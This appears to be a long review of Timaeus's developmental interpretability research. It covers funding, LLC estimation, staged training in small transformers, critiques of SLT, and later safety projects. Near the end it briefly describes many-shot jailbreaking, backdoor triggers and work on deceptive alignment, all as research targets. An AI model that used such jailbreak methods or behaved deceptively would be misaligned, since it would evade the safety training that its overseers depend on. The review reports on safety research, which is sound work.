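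Resolution's launch post asks for far more than the 2023 post did. Resolution set out to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. The earlier invitations were open to almost anyone, but Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers rather than people who still need substantial mentoring. It concedes that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers by drawing senior people away from other organisations. MATS had given Hoogland that kind of mentoring, and the courses at Iliad may now provide some of it.

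The research plan also became broader. "Towards Developmental Interpretability" focused on one theory, singular learning theory (SLT), and one kind of event in training, and allowed six months to judge the approach. Resolution aims to give greater confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that it will be safe. It is pursuing several approaches, "all of which could fail", with SLT among them, and is investing heavily in AI systems that can do some of the research. The founders write that SLT might show when to intervene in training to influence a model, but cannot determine how the model should behave. For that they look partly to scalable oversight, which develops ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Resolution has since added a team for agent foundations, the theory of how agents reason and make decisions.

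A portfolio of approaches protects the organisation if SLT proves less useful than its advocates hope, but it also makes failure harder to recognise, because another approach can always replace one that stalls. The launch post gives no date or result at which the founders would abandon an approach, and the published condition on the $52 million is about growth rather than findings. The founders planned for failure better than in 2023 in one respect, by saying they would want to warn people loudly if they found only obstacles to alignment. They gave this as a reason to stay independent of the AI companies.

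### How much the post caused

Timaeus's founders say they started planning it in June 2023, a month before the post, so it cannot have begun with the post. At the summit that same month, they met many of the people who would join the work. Hubinger already knew Hoogland, and the team had other grant requests under way. If they had never published on LessWrong, they could have put the same plan in the application, and Hubinger might well have supported it.

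The post still contributed directly to the first grant, since the grant application took its project from the post. It gave regrantors who had not attended the summit an argument to read, and it gave other researchers somewhere to respond in public, as Wentworth did in a comment. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, an earlier draft of the Manifund review, counted endorsements from Wentworth and Kosoy in the project's favour. Filan, whom Timaeus later listed alongside them as a supporter, had come to the subject through the summit lectures. Most plausibly, the post made the project faster to fund and easier to find, while the summit and earlier friendships supplied most of the people.

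Its influence on the 2026 grant is much harder to trace. By then Timaeus had been doing research for almost three years, Irving and his colleagues had joined, and the funder was spending far more. Manifund nevertheless calculated a "53x return" on donations to Timaeus in 2023. It credited Timaeus with 20 percent of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divided that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised that year. On this basis the original $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's whole regranting programme had cost.

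The 20 percent is a guess, as Manifund more or less acknowledges. If Timaeus deserved 10 percent, the multiple would be about 27. Counting only the $108 million base, with the share left at 20 percent, gives 36. A more basic problem is that the calculation treats a later grant as the value of an earlier one, although money raised is a cost that the research still has to justify. Manifund also chose this grant because it had done well, and later used the result to raise money for more regranting. The figure shows that an early donor found a project that large funders later wanted, but not how much the donation improved safety or how much of the growth would have happened without it.

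### Work beyond the founders

In his 2024 comments, Gleave gave Timaeus some credit for popularising the study of how networks change over training. He cited EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group whose interpretability team had begun its own research of this kind. Gleave knew the field, so his comments are some evidence of Timaeus's influence, but his ties to Timaeus make them less independent. Saphra had advocated such research before the 2023 post, so it is hard to say how much of the wider interest began with the post.

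People have also used the name without the theory. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) traces the field's theoretical foundation to work by Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic, who compared neural networks to compiled computer programs. A newcomer who started with this review could learn to study a model's training in detail without seeing a need for the learning coefficient.

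Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that 10 to 50 full-time equivalents work in this area. The category is broader than the original agenda, and the range is too wide to say much about growth. Timaeus alone expected to have up to 12 staff in 2025, so it could employ almost everyone in the field or only a minority.

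## What the research found when it tested the post's claims

The first phase of the 2023 plan was due to end in early 2024, and Timaeus reported on its first four months that February. Murfet's group in Melbourne did much of the research, and the researchers had finished most of the work on two of the four papers before Timaeus launched.

| Item in the 2023 plan | Position in February 2024 |
|---|---|
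| Complete the analysis of the toy model of superposition | Chen and colleagues did this |
| Do the same for induction heads | A new paper covered them in a small language model |
| Look for transitions in networks with known structure, from vision to code | The report covers two small transformers and some deep linear networks, but no vision or code models |
| Sort the weights at each transition into state and control variables | The report does not mention it |
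| Write an FAQ | The report does not mention it |
| Publish a list of open problems | Timaeus published one |
| Decide whether the approach "has legs" | Timaeus decided that it does |

Without the survey, it remained unclear how common transitions are, because the researchers mainly studied networks where they already had reason to expect them. Sorting the weights would have separated those that drive a transition (control variables) from those that respond to it (state variables). Someone may have tried this without publishing it.

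### How to estimate the learning coefficient

The work depended on measuring the LLC, λ, in real networks. Counting flat directions is easy for a short formula but hopeless for millions of weights, so Edmund Lau and colleagues built an estimator in 2023. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied it to each checkpoint in four steps:

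1. Measure the loss at the checkpoint.
2. Start a random walk there. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and adds random noise.
3. Average the loss over the walk.
4. Subtract the checkpoint's loss from this average and multiply by nβ, where n is the number of data points and a lower β means a noisier walk.

If many directions are flat, the noise often moves the weights without raising the loss, and the estimate is low. When the pull is weak, a direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss and so adds ½ to λ, which matches the counting rule in Murfet's ten-variable example. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power adds only ¼, so the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has λ = ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1. Steepness makes no difference, since 100w² adds the same ½ as w².

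For their language model, the researchers ran 20 walks of 200 steps from each checkpoint. They set nβ to 100/log 100, or about 21.7, so a walk whose average loss was 1 above the checkpoint's would give an estimate of about 21.7. The whole job took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

If the pull is too weak, the walk can escape to a better solution and make the network look simpler than it is. There is also a theoretical problem, because SLT defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is not at one. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied the paper, calls applying the LLC there a "slight sleight of hand". According to Timaeus, the estimator is accurate in deep linear networks (neural networks without the nonlinear units) of up to 100 million parameters, where theory gives exact values for comparison.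 That is good evidence for the estimator only on trained networks. With a strong enough pull, Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training, but they could not explain why the method worked. A strong pull also changes the estimate, so comparisons between checkpoints are more informative than the absolute numbers.

### What the estimates showed in two small transformers

The language model had about 3 million parameters in two layers of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. It learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The second transformer had about 50,000 parameters and learned to solve linear regression problems. In each problem, it received pairs of inputs and noisy outputs from a hidden linear rule and had to predict the output for the next input.

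To find stage boundaries, the researchers plotted the LLC against training time, smoothed the curve, and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the step number. A boundary is a plateau, where the slope is at or near zero. The result depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat a plateau must be, but once these are set, a program can find the boundaries without further judgement.

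| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position and learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Forms induction heads |
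| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None of significance |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the examples in each problem |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Continues to lose robustness as more weights collapse |
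| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None of significance |

The regression model's third and fourth stages are the strongest evidence for the method, because the model changed in ways the loss barely reflected. Over the two stages, the loss fell by only 0.12, while the LLC fell by 56.4. Many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero, which may explain part of the LLC's drop, because the output no longer depended on many of the other weights. Meanwhile, the model kept improving on typical problems but became less reliable on unusual ones.

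When the researchers retrained each model with five random seeds, the first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared every time. Standard measures of curvature missed three of the four boundaries in the regression model. But the loss curve clearly showed that model's first two boundaries, so only some of the stages were hidden. The researchers located the boundaries first and then searched for changes that matched them, which made it easier to find a match than if they had predicted the changes in advance.

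### From phase transitions to developmental stages

The 2023 post proposed studying networks one phase transition at a time. In its February 2024 report, Timaeus said the transitions in its transformers were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, and it adopted the term "developmental stages" from biology. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* gives another reason for the new term. Training in the toy model moves between critical points of the loss, where the slope is zero, but a language model's loss does not pass through a series of plateaus, and its slope never gets close to zero.

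This changed the hypothesis as well as the vocabulary. The results support the claim that training has distinct periods and that the LLC helps find them, at least in two small transformers. They do not show that the periods begin abruptly, or that each corresponds to a Bayesian phase transition.

A reader had anticipated part of the difficulty in a comment on the Timaeus announcement in October 2023. Many loss curves are S-shaped, with slow learning, then fast, then slow again. The reader pointed out that this shape can arise when a network needs several components that are useful only together, because improving one helps little until another is fairly strong. The shape can therefore appear without the shift between energy minima that physicists usually mean by a phase transition.

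Murfet replied that a Bayesian transition may still underlie a dynamical one, and he described a way to check. If training moves from one region to another with lower loss, and there is enough data, the main remaining condition for a Bayesian transition between them is that the new region has a higher λ, which researchers can estimate. He conceded that nobody had established such transitions outside toy models, but he was reasonably confident that they existed.

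Seven of the ten stages in the table pass his check. LM3, LR3 and LR4 fail because the loss and the LLC both fall. If only the two leading terms of the free energy formula mattered, the later region would be better at every amount of data, and the posterior would never need to switch. Hoogland and colleagues note that smaller terms may also play a role. Yet the LLC was most useful in LR3 and LR4, where the simplest version of the theory fitted worst. Passing the check is weak evidence, since gradual learning can also lower the loss and raise complexity.

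Better evidence for the trade-off came in 2025, when Liam Carroll and colleagues varied the number of tasks in the regression problem. According to Timaeus, transformers trained on few tasks memorised them, while those trained on many learned a general method. Those trained on an intermediate number learned the general method first and later replaced it with memorisation. The LLC of the memorised solution rose with the number of tasks, which would explain why that solution eventually became too complex to learn. In this setting, the competition between accuracy and simplicity seems to govern ordinary training runs.

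Gradual transitions weaken Wentworth's argument that transitions matter for safety because they are sudden. Stage LM4, for example, lasted 8,500 steps, about a sixth of the run. The remaining concern is that a slow change may be hidden. The heads of the induction circuit began to work together during LM2, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Early signs can therefore exist, but the researchers detected this one with a measure designed for a circuit they already knew about.

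### The four ways to fail

The new terminology made the "too infrequent" concern harder to test, because stages cover the whole run and every structure therefore forms in one of them by definition. The claim that stage boundaries line up with important changes could still prove false, and Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to produce visible plateaus. During LM5, which took up the last two thirds of training, the loss fell almost as much as in LM4, yet they found no significant new structure. This looks rather like the gradual learning described as a risk in the 2023 post.

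Transitions have not proved "too frequent" at the scale of the whole network, where each model had five stages. Stage LM5 split further in three of the five language runs, but the estimates are noisy late in training. Murfet was more worried about missing small transitions, and suggested in October 2023 that there might be a gap between the large ones, which are easy to see, and the small ones that matter for alignment. The results so far do not rule out this fifth way to fail.

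An LLC for the whole network does not locate a change, so it cannot show whether the change is "too large". George Wang and colleagues addressed this in a paper for the 2025 ICLR conference by measuring the LLC for one attention head at a time and for particular kinds of data. According to Timaeus, the heads of the 3-million-parameter model took on different roles over training, and these measurements tracked the process. Some induction heads specialised partly in computer code. Every head's LLC on particular data first rose and then fell. The results suggest that researchers can study some changes locally, though they already knew how to separate out heads.

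Researchers have done least to test whether structures are "too isolated". The induction circuit combines parts that formed in successive stages, so in at least one case the histories of separate parts are connected. Nobody in this line of work has yet combined such histories into an account of a whole language model.

### Timaeus's verdict and the critics'

In February 2024, Timaeus said it had "validated the basic premises" of the agenda. A year later it said it had validated SLT within the theory of deep learning, but added that this did not settle whether the methods would work on frontier models or improve safety. Its researchers were more cautious in their journal article (Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), where they called their findings "suggestive evidence" of a link between degeneracy and development and left establishing a causal connection to future work. The article's evidence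 supports this cautious claim better, because it covers two small models and shows that changes in degeneracy and development coincide.

Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who had attended the 2023 summit, argued that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise. The theory predicts that learning favours regions with a low λ, but a low λ need not correspond to a simple function. His example was a polynomial in which the coefficient of x⁴ is one parameter, that of x³ is a product of two, and so on up to the constant term, which is a product of five. Given the single data point (1, 1), he said, this model would be biased towards x⁴ over the constant 1, even though the constant is simpler.

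The example does not quite work. If the data cover many inputs, both functions have λ = 5/2, and x⁴ is favoured only by a smaller term that grows like log log n. But Murfet accepted that one could build a model of the kind Skalse had in mind. In his view, SLT comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, but it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Murfet said he had met people at the Berkeley meeting who thought it did, and he called Skalse's criticism of the messaging fair.

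The criticism weakens the introductions that recruited people more than it weakens the agenda. Skalse thought SLT might well help with sudden changes in training, and Murfet considered this its main value. Skalse was even less concerned than Murfet about the gap between Bayesian inference and SGD.

Kosoy wanted generalisation at the centre because alignment methods must themselves generalise correctly, and researchers need to know what conditions guarantee this. In her review of the 2023 post by Hoogland and colleagues, she identified two missing pieces, the relation to SGD and an account of what distinguishes neural network architectures from other singular models. The second is close to the question that Murfet had conceded to Skalse. She nevertheless thought that with both pieces in place, SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning.

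A later post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, disputes whether the experiments test SLT. It accepts the mathematics but points out that it holds as data grow without limit while the number of parameters stays fixed. A large network may need exponentially more data than it has parameters before the formula is reliable. The theory also requires exact degeneracy, because with unlimited data, a direction in the landscape that is only nearly flat counts as an ordinary sloping one.

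In one example, the author factorises a network's weight matrix into two smaller matrices. SLT gives a useful answer when some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the others are clearly larger. In real networks, the singular values tend to shrink smoothly, roughly as i^(−α) with α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the thousandth value is still about 6 percent of the first, and no clear gap separates the large values from the small ones. The author says SLT then fails to predict even how the free energy grows with the amount of data.

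Murfet had given a partial answer in his discussion with Skalse. He said that whether the infinite-data formula is useful is an empirical question, and that it had worked surprisingly well on modest amounts of data in the toy model. But that network has 18 parameters, and the objection is about networks with very many. The later post praises Timaeus's experiments and accepts that the LLC measures something real, but favors describing the results in terms of statistical physics. On this view, the tools could work even if the theory behind them does not apply to large networks.

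### Larger models and safety projects

By February 2025, Timaeus had scaled LLC estimation to models with billions of parameters. It found that a few hundred samples from a handful of random walks often gave consistent measurements, and it borrowed methods from standard optimisers to make the settings easier to choose. This removed a serious practical obstacle, but consistent estimates may not mean the same thing in a large model as in a small one, so the objection about finite data remains.

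The research also moved from observing development towards controlling it. *You Are What You Eat*, a 2025 position paper by Timaeus researchers and collaborators, set out to connect patterns in the training data, the shape of the loss landscape, the path of training, and the algorithms inside the finished model. If researchers understood these connections, they could in principle choose data that produce the behaviour they want. Timaeus began to measure "susceptibilities", which show how a model responds to small changes in its data. *Patterning*, which George Wang and Murfet released in January 2026 and presented at that year's ICML conference, continued this applied work and targeted biases in reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Timaeus still considered development central, but noted that researchers could also use SLT to interpret models without studying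 their development.

Progress on direct safety applications was slower. In August 2026, Hoogland closed the funding request that Timaeus had posted two years earlier and reported on its four proposed projects:

- The project on evaluations asked whether the LLC could distinguish a model that had memorised a benchmark from one that had learned to solve it. Timaeus worked on this with the UK AI Security Institute but did not publish it, partly because other researchers had developed some of the key ideas independently. Some of the rest went into a 2025 paper on compression.
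- Timaeus did not build a backdoor detector, a tool for finding hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Someone else completed a similar project successfully with a closely related method.
- The project on simplicity and deceptive alignment became part of the position paper, and its applied work continued in *Patterning*.
- Timaeus did not do the project on many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples to overcome a model's safety training. It studied related questions in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*.

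Hoogland attributed the changes to the shortage of money and shifting research priorities. The backdoor result is encouraging for the method because an outside researcher got a related tool to work. But in 2023 the founders expected concrete alignment techniques within two years, and in February 2025 they hoped to demonstrate safety improvements on frontier models within 6 to 12 months. Hoogland's closing report describes papers and continuing research, but no such demonstration.
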